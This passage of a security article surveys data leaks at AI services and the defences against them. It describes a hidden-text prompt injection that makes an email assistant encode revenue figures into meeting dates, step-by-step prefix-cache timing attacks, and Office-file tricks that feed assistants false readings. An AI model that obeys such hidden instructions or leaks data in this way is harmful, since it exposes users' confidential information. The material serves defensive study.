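Storage leaks tend to be much larger, because an archive can hold everything that customers have uploaded over months or years. They can also expose files to people who are not customers. Cloud companies store files in containers called buckets, and if someone sets a bucket to public, anyone who finds its address can download the contents.

302.ai sells access to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, in a public storage bucket that 302.ai owned. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), images, video and audio took up almost all the space, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs and more than 26,000 ZIP archives of conversation data, some of which included users' attached files.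 Cybernews found documents that people had apparently uploaded for private analysis, and logs from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot.

The data went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental, and they found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files. That is only mildly reassuring, because the best evidence would be the bucket's access logs, which outside researchers normally cannot see. The exposed files were copies that 302.ai kept itself, and the exposure did not involve a breach at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A customer might have studied those companies' privacy terms closely and still had documents exposed.

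Requiring people to log in keeps customers' documents separate only if the software also checks what each person may read. The mobile app Chat & Ask AI kept its data in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. A configuration error let anyone easily register as an "authenticated" user and open the app's storage, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI chat app leaked millions of users private conversations*. A researcher who calls himself Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users and extracted a sample of a million to analyse.

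Harry told Codeway, the app's developer, about the error on January 20, 2026, and Codeway reportedly fixed it within hours. He then tested 200 iOS apps and found the same error in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. His sample may not be representative, but the error is clearly common.

Other companies have responded more slowly. In 2024 Cybernews found that the chatbot company WotNot had left 346,381 files, including passports and medical records, in a public storage bucket. WotNot took more than two months to close it after the first warning, according to Bitdefender's *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*. WotNot said the bucket was for customers on its free plan.

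In 2026 the security firm Dragos found evidence that outsiders were using leaked data. Between July and November, it sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web addresses and fake login credentials, known as canary tokens, which alert their owner when anyone uses them. Outsiders opened the addresses and tried the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, unauthorised access to prompts by companies that sell model access through online marketplaces, and poor handling of data.

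Dragos identified the Chinese AI company MiniMax as one source of the leaks. MiniMax's cloud systems exposed confidential data even from users who had opted out of storage, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). An opt-out setting therefore protects a document only if the provider's systems apply it. The finding does not imply that every service Dragos tested had leaked data.

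### Keeping customers apart

Suppose a program retrieves file 4711 from a database. In a weak design, the programmer has to remember to add a condition to the query that the file belongs to the customer requesting it. A large application may contain hundreds of such queries, and forgetting the condition in one is enough to cause a leak.

In a stronger design, the program first proves which tenant it is serving. The database then automatically adds the condition to every request and refuses any request without a tenant. A programmer's oversight therefore produces an empty result or an error instead of another company's file. Uzonyi recommends applying this rule to caches and document searches as well, and using cryptography to tie the user's identity to the request so that software along the way cannot change it. Document search is more complicated because colleagues in the same tenant often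 have different permissions. Uzonyi also advises against sharing prompt caches between tenants that handle sensitive data, partly because response times can reveal what another customer has sent.

Database rules would not have prevented OpenAI's 2023 leak, because the system correctly retrieved one customer's details for that customer but then delivered them to another. To prevent this, software has to label each piece of data with its owner's identity and compare that with the recipient's identity just before delivery. The same method can protect a model's answer if the answer keeps the identifier of the original request until delivery. But it cannot identify the source of each sentence in the answer, because the model has combined its sources into new text. The provider therefore also has to check who owns each passage before adding it to the model's context.

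Encryption helps more if each tenant has a separate key. With ordinary storage encryption, the cloud service automatically decrypts files for anyone allowed to open them, which means everyone if the bucket is public. If the application encrypts each tenant's files before storing them and keeps the keys elsewhere, a stranger who downloads the bucket can't read the files. This works only if the system that holds the keys also checks which tenant is making the request. Separate keys don't protect data that the software has already decrypted, such as the account details in OpenAI's cache or the email that ChatGPT fetched in Check Point's demonstration.

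A provider needs to separate tenants' sandboxes in the services they use as well as the machines they run on. If two tenants' sandboxes can both write to and read from a service, they can use it to pass data to each other. A package repository for sandboxes should therefore be read-only, including its notes and labels, or each tenant should get its own copy. The provider also has to review everything else a sandbox can reach, because sandboxes could exchange data through a log or an error-reporting service.

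Providers can test for these leaks continuously. In a simple test, the provider creates two artificial customers and puts a unique random string in the first customer's files. An automated program, acting as the second customer, then tries to obtain the string through search, caches, sandboxes and direct file requests. If it ever succeeds, data has leaked, because the model could not have made up the same random string. Uzonyi recommends running such tests regularly on the live service, since a system that was secure at launch may not stay secure.

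Tests that find no leaks do not rule out rare ones. If each request has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A million clean tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a leak rate above about three per million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could have a rate just below that and still leak nearly 3,000 times a day.

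Even this calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's 2023 bug appeared when servers cancelled requests at the wrong moment, so a test that let every request finish would have missed it. Good tests have to cancel requests, overload the servers and run again after each change to the software. Ownership checks on live traffic can catch rarer faults because they cover every request.

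A customer can run a smaller version of Dragos's experiment by placing a canary token in a harmless test document and uploading it. An alert from an unknown visitor would be strong evidence that someone had read the document, but it would not show which of the companies handling the document had leaked it. The absence of an alert would not prove that the document was safe, because a careful thief might never trigger the token.

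## How shared caches can reveal another customer's text

The speed of an answer can reveal what another customer has sent, even when every answer goes to the right customer. A prefix cache lets a server reuse its work on the opening of an earlier request when a new request starts with the same text. If customers share such a cache, an attacker with an ordinary account can send a guess at someone else's text and see whether the answer starts unusually quickly, which suggests that the guess matches.

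### How the cache saves time

Before a model writes its first word, it must process the whole context. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. The server keeps both in memory because the model uses them again for every word it writes.

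A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who ask a model to imagine it is an IT expert and explain how to install an operating system. If the requests differ only in the last word, "Windows" or "Linux", the server can reuse the keys and values for everything before that word. It can reuse none of them if the second user adds "please" at the start.

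Such overlaps are common because software often puts the same instructions before every user's question. NVIDIA describes a travel assistant whose instructions take up the first 30 tokens of each request. The time until the first word of the answer is roughly

T = a + b(n − h),

where n is the number of tokens in the request, h is the number already in the cache, a is a fixed delay for the network and other overheads, and b is the processing time per uncached token. Suppose a is 200 milliseconds and b is 0.1. A 10,000-token request then takes 1,200 milliseconds from scratch, but only 250 if the cache holds the first 9,500 tokens.

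### Testing guesses one token at a time

Suppose an attacker knows how another customer's request begins and wants to learn the next ten tokens, each with 1,000 possible values. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible texts, far too many to try.

The cache lets the attacker test each token separately. The attacker sends the known opening followed by one candidate for the next token, and tries other candidates until an answer starts slightly sooner. The attacker then adds the correct token to the opening and moves on to the next. This takes at most 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 guesses, and about half that on average. The attacker can reduce the number further by using a language model on their own computer to find the most likely words and trying those first.

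Two things make this harder in practice. In the example above, one more cached token saves only 0.1 milliseconds. If response times typically vary by 20 milliseconds, the attacker would need about 8 × (20 ÷ 0.1)² = 320,000 measurements each of hits and misses for the difference in their averages to be twice its standard error. Repeating a guess also makes the results unreliable, because the attacker's own request enters the cache and makes the next one fast.

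Many servers also store text in blocks. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, uses blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker learns nothing until they guess all 16 correctly, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), raising the minimum shared unit from one token to four cut the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49%. But blocks offer little protection if the attacker already knows most of the text in them. For example, if a standard form has one blank for a maximum price, the attacker may only have to try the possible prices.

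Cached text doesn't last long. Wu and colleagues estimate that it needs roughly a megabyte of memory per token, so a 30,000-token quotation would take up about 30 gigabytes. Servers therefore discard old entries under rules designed for speed rather than privacy, as *Mirage* (2026) notes. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic, five to ten minutes for OpenAI and hours to days for the Chinese company DeepSeek. A large service also has many machines, so the attacker's guess may go to one that never processed the victim's text.

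Finally, the attacker has to know everything that comes before the secret, word for word. If the buyer's question comes before the quotation in the context, the supplier must reproduce the question exactly before it can test anything after it. The same applies to a user's name or the current date in the instructions. Software that builds every request from a template can remove this protection. If a purchasing tool always sends the same public instructions, then the quotation, then the price limits, the supplier might know everything up to the first secret price, because it wrote the quotation.

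### What researchers have recovered

Wu and colleagues attacked their own server, which ran Llama 2 13B on one graphics processor. The server's software, SGLang, gave priority to waiting requests that had more of their opening text in the cache. The researchers could therefore rely on the order of the responses instead of measuring small differences in time. They sent a group of dummy requests, then their candidates, then more dummies. The server answered a correct candidate between the two groups of dummies, and the wrong ones after both.

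With no prior knowledge of the prompts, the researchers recovered at least part of 95% of them. They needed an average of about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses per prompt, depending on the collection, not counting the dummies. They fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions, but only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, which were more irregular.

The attack took fewer guesses when the researchers knew the template. In 99% of cases, they then recovered at least part of what the user had typed, using about 950 to 3,100 guesses per prompt. For one health template, they needed only 60 requests to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. They did not test a public cloud service.

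In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later reduced the number of guesses by training the attacker's model on questions from the victim's field, with extra training on specialist words that were hard for it to predict. They also used their own SGLang server. The table gives results for the smallest attacking model, which has three billion parameters.

| Victim's questions | Success within 1,000 requests, before and after training | Success within 10,000 requests, after training | Average requests per token, before and after training |
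|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 37% → 55% | 99% | 42 → 22 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 3% → 31% | 94% | 629 → 209 |
| Finance (FinanceBench) | 2% → 90% | 100% | 241 → 19 |

The finance result is the most striking, but it comes from only 50 test questions, and the attacker had trained on other questions from the same collection. Training the model on finance questions made the attack less efficient on the medical exam, where it needed 24% more requests per token than with no training.

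Commercial services have proved harder to attack. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a 5,000-token prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. Each test compared 250 response times for the second account's matching prompts with 250 for unrelated prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers.

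Both OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service were among the seven, but only for an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer organisation, as their documentation said. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model.

Even with these long matches, timing did not always reveal whether text was cached. Detection scored about 0.8 for most services, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts, because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. They could only take text they already had and check whether someone had recently sent it.

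A long private document is therefore a poor target. At the 126 to 212 guesses per token that Wu and colleagues needed without prior knowledge, a 30,000-token contract would take about four to six million guesses, and the attacker would have to finish before the server discarded the text. A single name that the attacker cannot guess would also stop the attack. A short secret in a familiar template is much more exposed, even if the template is long.

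### Who shares a cache now

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but only by organisation for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. DeepSeek said in 2024 that it gave each user a separate cache, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. Google's Gemini also caches automatically, and Sun and colleagues found no sharing between customers in any valid test.

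These boundaries should stop another company from probing the buyer's requests, though colleagues in the same organisation or workspace may still share a cache. These studies tested APIs, not the ordinary chat windows of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot.

The separation can fail when a company buys access through a relay, a service that passes requests to several providers. A relay often sends many customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treats them as one customer and lets them share a cache. Sun and colleagues set up five open-source relay programs and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default. With all five programs and both providers, a customer could detect text sent by another customer who shared the same account.

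The researchers also tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, with 28 popular models. They found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of them, which carried about a third of the sample's traffic. Most of the other tests were inconclusive. On one affected route, the sharing disappeared when each customer supplied its own provider key.

Many APIs report how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues used this number to recover eight secret words in a row from a second account that they controlled. They knew that each word was one of four possibilities, which left 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. Because they could test one word at a time, they had to try only 8 × 4 = 32 candidates. Checks to rule out the effects of their own requests brought the total to 258.

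This case was favourable to the attacker. With 2,048 possibilities for each word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. Two attempts with only eight possibilities per word failed because a request missed the cached opening. Even so, the experiment shows that network noise does not protect customers if the service reports cache use directly.

A relay customer can more easily check whether someone has recently sent a particular document. For example, a supplier with a leaked copy of a tender could learn that someone using the same provider account was working on it, but not who. The supplier would also need to reproduce any text that came before the tender.

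### What it costs to separate customers

A provider could hide the time difference by delaying fast answers. Chu and colleagues argue that it would have to make them almost as slow as the slowest uncached answers, which would remove most of the benefit to users. Delays also wouldn't prevent leaks through reported token counts.

Giving each user a separate cache stops an attacker from reusing a victim's entries, which is what causes the leak. Gu and colleagues expected this to reduce efficiency only slightly, since different users rarely send the same long opening. Chu and colleagues found that the loss depends on the workload. In one collection of chats, 25% of the text was reusable between users and only 7% within one user's requests. In another, 9% was reusable between users and 31% within one user's requests.

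In the first speed tests, giving each user a separate cache made the first word arrive 2% to 9% later on a 13-billion-parameter model and 8% to 39% later on a 70-billion-parameter one. In a later test with long conversations, the delay was 50% for a large Qwen model and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. One cache per company should cause less delay, because colleagues could still reuse each other's entries, but the tests did not measure this.

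Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to recover some of the lost speed. It keeps new text private until software has checked it for sensitive content, then shares whatever passes. If the pattern of reuse later looks like an attack, SafeKV makes the text private again. The system cut the delays in the conversation test to 12% and 34%. In more than 94% of attack periods, the attacker could not reliably tell whether sensitive text was in the cache.

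*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but can share the text on either side of a sensitive word. The attacker directly recovered none of the words marked as sensitive, but could infer about 2% of them from the surrounding text. The first word of the reply arrived 2.4 to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing between requests. This comparison favors the system, because the researchers first loaded the cache with a nearly identical copy of each request. They also did not compare the system with separate caches for each company.

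Both systems depend on recognising what is secret, and the researchers tested them mainly on personal data. A maximum price for a bearing contains no name or account number, so a detector of this kind would probably leave it in the shared cache. A provider can add its own rules, but it can hardly write one for every customer's trade secrets.

Sun and colleagues propose sharing only instructions that the operator knows to be public, and keeping everything after them separate for each customer. This requires no judgement about a document's contents. They estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 chat requests, preceded by the long public instructions that coding assistants use. Separating everything made processing 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive as sharing everything, whereas sharing only the public instructions added 1.7% to 2.5%. A relay can't fully enforce this by itself, because the provider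 must keep the relay's customers' caches apart, and no provider in the study offered API customers a guaranteed way to do that within one account.

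## How document search can ignore permissions within a company

Separating tenants keeps other companies from seeing the purchasing department's price limits, but employees of the same company share one search index. When an engineer without access to the limits asks what the company pays for bearings, the retrieval software has to leave the limits out, even though they match the question best.

### Checking permissions before or after the search

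The correct rule is to return the best-matching passages among those the asker may read:

results(u, q) = the k passages most similar to q in the set { p : u ∈ A(p) }

Here u is the person asking, q is the question, and A(p) is the set of people who may read passage p. Suppose the index holds six passages and the assistant retrieves three of them (k = 3).

| Passage | Similarity to the question | May the engineer read it? |
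|---|---|---|
| Price limits for bearings | 0.92 | No |
| Notes for the supplier negotiation | 0.88 | No |
| Bearing catalogue | 0.81 | Yes |
| Framework contract | 0.79 | No |
| Maintenance manual | 0.74 | Yes |
| Design standard | 0.70 | Yes |

Under this rule, the engineer's search returns the catalogue, the manual and the design standard. It would return the same results if the price limits did not exist, so the engineer can learn nothing about them from the search.

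A common alternative is to search first and check permissions afterwards. The three best matches are then the price limits, the negotiation notes and the catalogue, and the check removes the first two. The engineer gets an answer based only on the catalogue passage, although two other passages the engineer had permission to read were available.

This shortage gets worse for people with narrow permissions. If someone can read only 5% of the passages, and those are no more relevant than the rest, a search that fetches ten passages returns an average of half a readable passage, and none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The software would have to fetch about 200 passages to expect ten readable ones.

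Checking permissions after the search can also leak information. If the assistant normally cites ten sources and this time cites seven, the engineer can guess that three hidden files were among the best matches. Repeating the question with different suppliers' names might then reveal which supplier the hidden files concern. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) warns that the order of results can leak information too, and proposes deciding permissions from labels alone, before the software fetches any content.

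*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. In one study, searching before checking permissions exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. This figure appears to count passages that reached the software before the check, which is less serious than a person reading them, but a single faulty filter is then enough to put them in the model's context. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own, but useful as a backup to an earlier check.

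Filtering before the search requires every passage to have a label recording who may read it, and some labels will be missing or wrong. Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in their own test system and set it to treat unlabelled passages as open to everyone. The models then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled passages as closed would have prevented this, but it would also have hidden some files from people entitled to them.

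Labels also go out of date. If each passage's label names the people allowed to read it, the software may have to update many thousands of passages when one buyer changes jobs, and the buyer keeps access to each passage until its label is updated. Labelling passages with a group, such as "purchasing", avoids most of this work because the list of members is stored in one place.

Filtering by permission during the search can also make it miss documents the user is allowed to read. Large indexes save time by comparing the question with only some passages. Many follow links from one passage to similar ones until they stop finding better matches. If a filter excludes most passages, the search can run out of links before it reaches those the user is allowed to read. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites research showing that filters undermine the assumptions on which these indexes rely.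 Missing a document doesn't leak information, but it gives developers a reason to prefer filtering after the search.

A separate index for each group of readers gives strong protection, but many files belong to more than one group. Ten departments can form 1,023 combinations, and a company can't keep an index for each. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) offers a compromise in which software copies some blocks of passages and merges others to stay within a storage limit.

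### Who enforces the filter

Even a filter that runs at the right time can fail if only the application's code enforces it. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let applications keep many users' chat histories in one store and select the right history with a conversation ID. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40966* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker could put a search condition inside the ID and make the store return other people's conversations, including passwords and other secrets. The flaw affected only applications that used one particular memory component and accepted an ID from the user.

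The database can enforce permissions itself, as it can for tenants, so nobody has to remember to add the condition. Liu and colleagues report a test in which this cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% of queries to zero in 1,000. If they ran 1,000 queries on each version, the difference is two leaks against none, which could easily be due to chance.

Some systems instead use AI to decide what a person should be allowed to see. One filter, ARBITER, made the right decision for 85% of 389 queries, but did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter on a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms. Another, designed to catch confidential requests, caught only 74% of them when users didn't name the project they were asking about. These error rates are too high for a filter that is the only protection for a file such as a salary list, though they might be acceptable for one that only shows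 a warning.

Telling the model to keep certain documents secret is an even weaker protection, because the documents are already in its context. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, advises against relying on hidden instructions alone to enforce permissions, according to SC Media.

### Files that were always open to everyone

Even a perfect filter exposes files whose permissions are too loose, a problem called oversharing. Three years ago, for example, someone may have saved a copy of the price limits on a site open to all staff so that one colleague could check a formula. Hardly anyone else knew about it, and a keyword search would have found it only if someone happened to guess words in it.

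The assistant removes this accidental protection by searching for meaning rather than exact words. When it shows the engineer the file, the software follows the rule correctly, since the engineer is in A(p), but the mistake is in A(p).

In November 2024, a report on the technology site Slashdot described how customers found that Microsoft's Copilot could let staff read human resources documents and the chief executive's emails. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), who all work at Microsoft, cite it in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* as an example of confidential data leaking during ordinary work, without any attack.

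The lasting fix is to correct the permissions, which can take a long time in a company with millions of files. In the meantime, an administrator can use Restricted Content Discovery to hide a whole SharePoint site from Copilot. The feature does not change who can open the files, so an employee with the link can still read them. It also stops the purchasing department from finding its own files on that site through Copilot.

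### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Companies can also attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to mail and documents. A data loss prevention policy can then stop Copilot from using anything with a given label, even when the person asking has permission to read it. According to Microsoft, a blocked item can still appear among the sources of an answer, but Copilot does not access or use its content.

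In January 2026 this policy failed for some email. In service advisory CW1226324, dated February 3, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot's chat process messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the advisory and reports that customers had first complained on January 21. Messages in other folders seemed unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that Copilot may have read incoming mail too, because a sent reply often includes the message it answers.

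Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the policy after the repair, and Copilot said it had found an internal reference to a fictitious "Project Bunny" but could not disclose the content. The policy should work this way, although the reply still confirms that a confidential message about the project exists.

Microsoft told the BBC that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health service workers in England. The National Health Service said that drafts and sent messages stayed with their creators and that no patient information was exposed, according to a news report on GMX.

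These statements are consistent with the fault as Microsoft described it, because Copilot was summarising people's own mail for them, but they don't answer the main complaint. A company that sets this policy wants to keep some text out of the assistant altogether, partly because a summary can end up in a new document that has no label. For several weeks the policy failed to keep out sent mail, which Office 365 for IT Pros considered an easy case to test before release.

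### Clearing everyone who will see the answer

So far the permission check has concerned one person, the asker. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this is not enough when other people will see the result. They describe an attack on an assistant that drafts email:

1. Bob sends Alice a message suggesting a meeting. Hidden text tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date.
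2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, which she is allowed to read, and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
4. The draft suggests meeting on May 7. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it.

A check on Alice's permissions passes at every step. Reading the draft doesn't help her either, because a date looks harmless. Three proposed dates could encode any four-digit price, since there are 31³ = 29,791 ways to choose three days of the month in order.

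Bhatt and colleagues doubt that software can reliably detect the hidden request, because Alice's manager might send the same request for good reasons. The requests differ in who will receive the answer. They therefore propose that the assistant may use a document only if everyone in the exchange can read it. In the formula above, the condition u ∈ A(p) becomes P ⊆ A(p), where P is the set of participants. If Bob can't read the revenue report, the assistant must leave it out or get Alice's explicit consent. An assistant that sends mail without review must leave it out.

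If the permission lists are correct, this rule gives a guarantee that a filter for suspicious text cannot, because a model that never receives the revenue can't encode it in a date, however Bob words his instruction. Asking for Alice's consent weakens the guarantee but is better than having her review the finished draft, because she would see which document the assistant would use and for whom. The system also has to know every recipient. If an injected instruction sends data to a website, the attacker who runs the site will not be on the list of participants.

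The strict rule makes the assistant less helpful. If each of five colleagues could read a randomly chosen half of the company's documents, the five would have only about 3% of them in common (0.5⁵). Real colleagues have far more in common than that, but outsiders can usually read almost none of the company's documents. When the buyer replies to a supplier, the rule would exclude nearly every internal file, including harmless ones such as the delivery schedule. The buyer would have to approve many requests for consent, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Bhatt and colleagues do not estimate how much worse the answers would become.

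They apply the same principle to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a company's own files. A fine-tuned model might repeat or paraphrase those files to any employee who asks, and a search filter can't prevent this. Under their rule, a person may use the model only if that person may read every document in its training set.

This means the company must choose between including more documents and serving more users. Suppose all four people in an office can read the style guide, but only two can also read the contracts and the price limits. The company can train a model on the style guide for all four people, or on all three documents for those two. Bhatt and colleagues compare such options by multiplying the number of documents by the number of users, which gives 4 for the first option and 6 for the second.

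Finding the best combination in a large company is computationally very hard. The paper's shortcut starts with the groups that already appear in permission lists. For each group, the software collects every document the whole group can read, then adds anyone else who can read all of those documents. Microsoft uses an initial version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. A model trained this way can still become unsafe when someone later loses access to one of its training documents, and the paper leaves such changes to future work.

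*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* extends the idea to facts that an assistant remembers between conversations. The assistant records each fact with a list of the people present. A fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob can appear later in a private chat with Bob, but one from a private chat with Alice cannot. An earlier study tested a rule of this kind in 79 artificial scenarios and found no forbidden facts in the context.

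### What the index itself can reveal

An index is also a copy of the documents, because text can be recovered from its embeddings even though they look unreadable. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists this as one of five risks, along with poor access control, leaks between groups that share an index, poisoned documents and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. It recommends permission-aware stores, strict partitions between groups, checks on incoming data, and tamper-proof logs of every retrieval.

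The entry fell from eighth place to ninth in the list OWASP (2026) published in August. The ranking is a rough guide at best. Three-quarters of its weight comes from a vote by practitioners and a quarter from recorded incidents, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

To recover text from an embedding, an attacker needs a copy of the stored numbers, for example from a stolen backup. A program called Vec2Text then guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess and revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer together. In a study by Ye and colleagues that Liu and colleagues summarise, the recovered text scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of how closely word sequences match the original, where 100 is a perfect match. The score fell to 12 when the researchers encrypted the embeddings in a way that preserved the distances between them, so that search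 still worked.

How well the attack works depends on the text. In another study, Vec2Text recovered almost nothing from clinical notes, even without a defence, because its training had not prepared it for medical language. A list of part numbers might be similarly hard to recover, but an attacker could train a better program on similar documents. The same study found that some indexes only mark an embedding as deleted, and that attackers can still recover text from it until the company rebuilds the index. Deleting a contract from SharePoint may therefore leave an embedding in the search system from which an attacker could recover part of the contract.

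An attacker without a copy of the index can still try to find out whether it contains a particular document. In a membership test, the attacker typically asks questions that the assistant would answer differently if it had the document. Abouelenein and Torki, whose work Liu and colleagues also summarise, found that one such test was 70.22% accurate. When they built the store with a method that adds calibrated randomness to limit the influence of any one document, the test's accuracy fell to 53.60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing if half the tested documents were present. The system's answers also became 2.6% less accurate.

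What an attacker learns from a 70% accurate test depends on what they already suspect. If a supplier thinks there is a 1% chance that the buyer has a rival's quotation, a positive result raises that to only about 2%, assuming the test is equally accurate whether or not the document is present. If the supplier thinks the chance is 50%, the same result raises it to 70%.

The most direct attack is to ask the assistant for the stored passages. This matters most when a company lets people ask questions about documents that it doesn't want them to copy, as with a support chatbot that uses internal manuals. Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 Wikipedia and scientific documents and wrote three questions about hidden facts for each. Without protection, the models copied long passages word for word in 64% to 89% of cases under ordinary retrieval. Adding a guard that removed any run of eight words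 matching a protected document reduced the long copying to zero.

The guard did much less to protect the facts. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The figure was 3.3% after one question, so a single-question test would have made the guard look very effective. Only 11 of the 118 studies in the review tested an attacker who could ask several questions and adapt them to the replies, while 108 reported that their defence improved protection.

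A guard against copied wording also protects some documents better than others. It might stop the assistant from reciting a page of the framework contract, but it can miss a price limit, because the assistant can reveal that single number in a sentence that copies no wording from the spreadsheet.

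## How the text a model reads can differ from the page a person sees

Permission checks control which files an assistant may use, but they don't ensure that the model reads what a person sees in them. Extractors, the programs that pull text from files for the model, skip many of the steps Word, Excel or a PDF viewer uses to display a page. What the model receives can therefore differ from what a person sees when opening the file, a difference called extraction divergence.

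A supplier could create such a difference on purpose. Suppose a quotation shows the buyer a price of €12, but the text the assistant reads lists €9. The assistant ranks the supplier first, and the company orders at €12.

### How extractors read Office files

A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of smaller files. In a spreadsheet, one holds the cell values, another their formats, and others the comments and document properties. The standard for combining them is more than 5,000 pages long. Li divides an extractor's work into selecting, interpreting and ordering content.

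Selection errors can remove visible text. In one of Li's examples, the footer of a pump manual gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Word stores footers separately from the main text, and some extractors read only the main text. The model then summarises the manual without the limit, and the summary gives no sign that anything is missing. Extractors can also include text that Word hides. Li's second example is a compliance report with a hidden sentence claiming that the company has passed a SOC 2 Type II security audit.

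How software interprets a file matters most in spreadsheets. A cell can store 1,000,000 with a format that displays amounts in thousands, so Excel shows $1,000. Most extractors ignore the format and output 1,000,000. Formulas cause a similar problem because Excel saves each formula with its last result. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker has changed a formula's saved result to 92,874. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, but an extractor that cannot calculate formulas reads the altered result.

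Text extracted from slides can come out in the wrong order, because each text box has a position but the standard does not say which box to read first. Li placed three boxes side by side so that they read "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor covers the client's losses. The file lists the boxes from right to left, so an extractor that follows the file's order outputs "Client indemnifies Contractor".

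Other extractors sort the boxes from top to bottom. To mislead these too, Li placed each box far less than a pixel higher than the one on its left, so the rightmost box comes first. The model receives the same words that appear on the slide, but in an order that puts the obligation on the wrong party.

Li's last attack uses hidden text and exploits the way extractors join fragments. A person reading an audit report sees a data transfer described as "authorized", but the hidden letters "un" come just before the word. The extractor joins the two pieces, so the model receives "unauthorized".

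To find out how common these errors are, Li put unique strings in different places in Office files and checked which ones appeared in the output of ten widely used extractors. In 31 places, the output of at least one extractor differed from the normal view of the document. In 19 of these, extractors exposed content a person would not see, and in the other 12 they dropped visible content. PowerPoint extractors mostly added hidden material, such as speaker notes and text outside the slide, while Word extractors mostly left out visible content.

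Display rules caused errors even when the extractors read the right content. Six of the seven extractors that handle spreadsheets output the stored value of one million instead of the displayed $1,000. Four of the five that handle PowerPoint put a test slide's text boxes in the wrong order.

### Tests on eight assistants

In October 2026, Li tried the five attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which write and run programs to complete a task. Li gave the chat assistants the request "Summarize this file" and the coding agents a question or task suited to each document. None of the files contained an instruction to the model. An attack succeeded if the answer used the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The table shows successes out of ten trials.

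| System | Hidden claim | Missing footer | Number format | Reversed clause | Hidden "un" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
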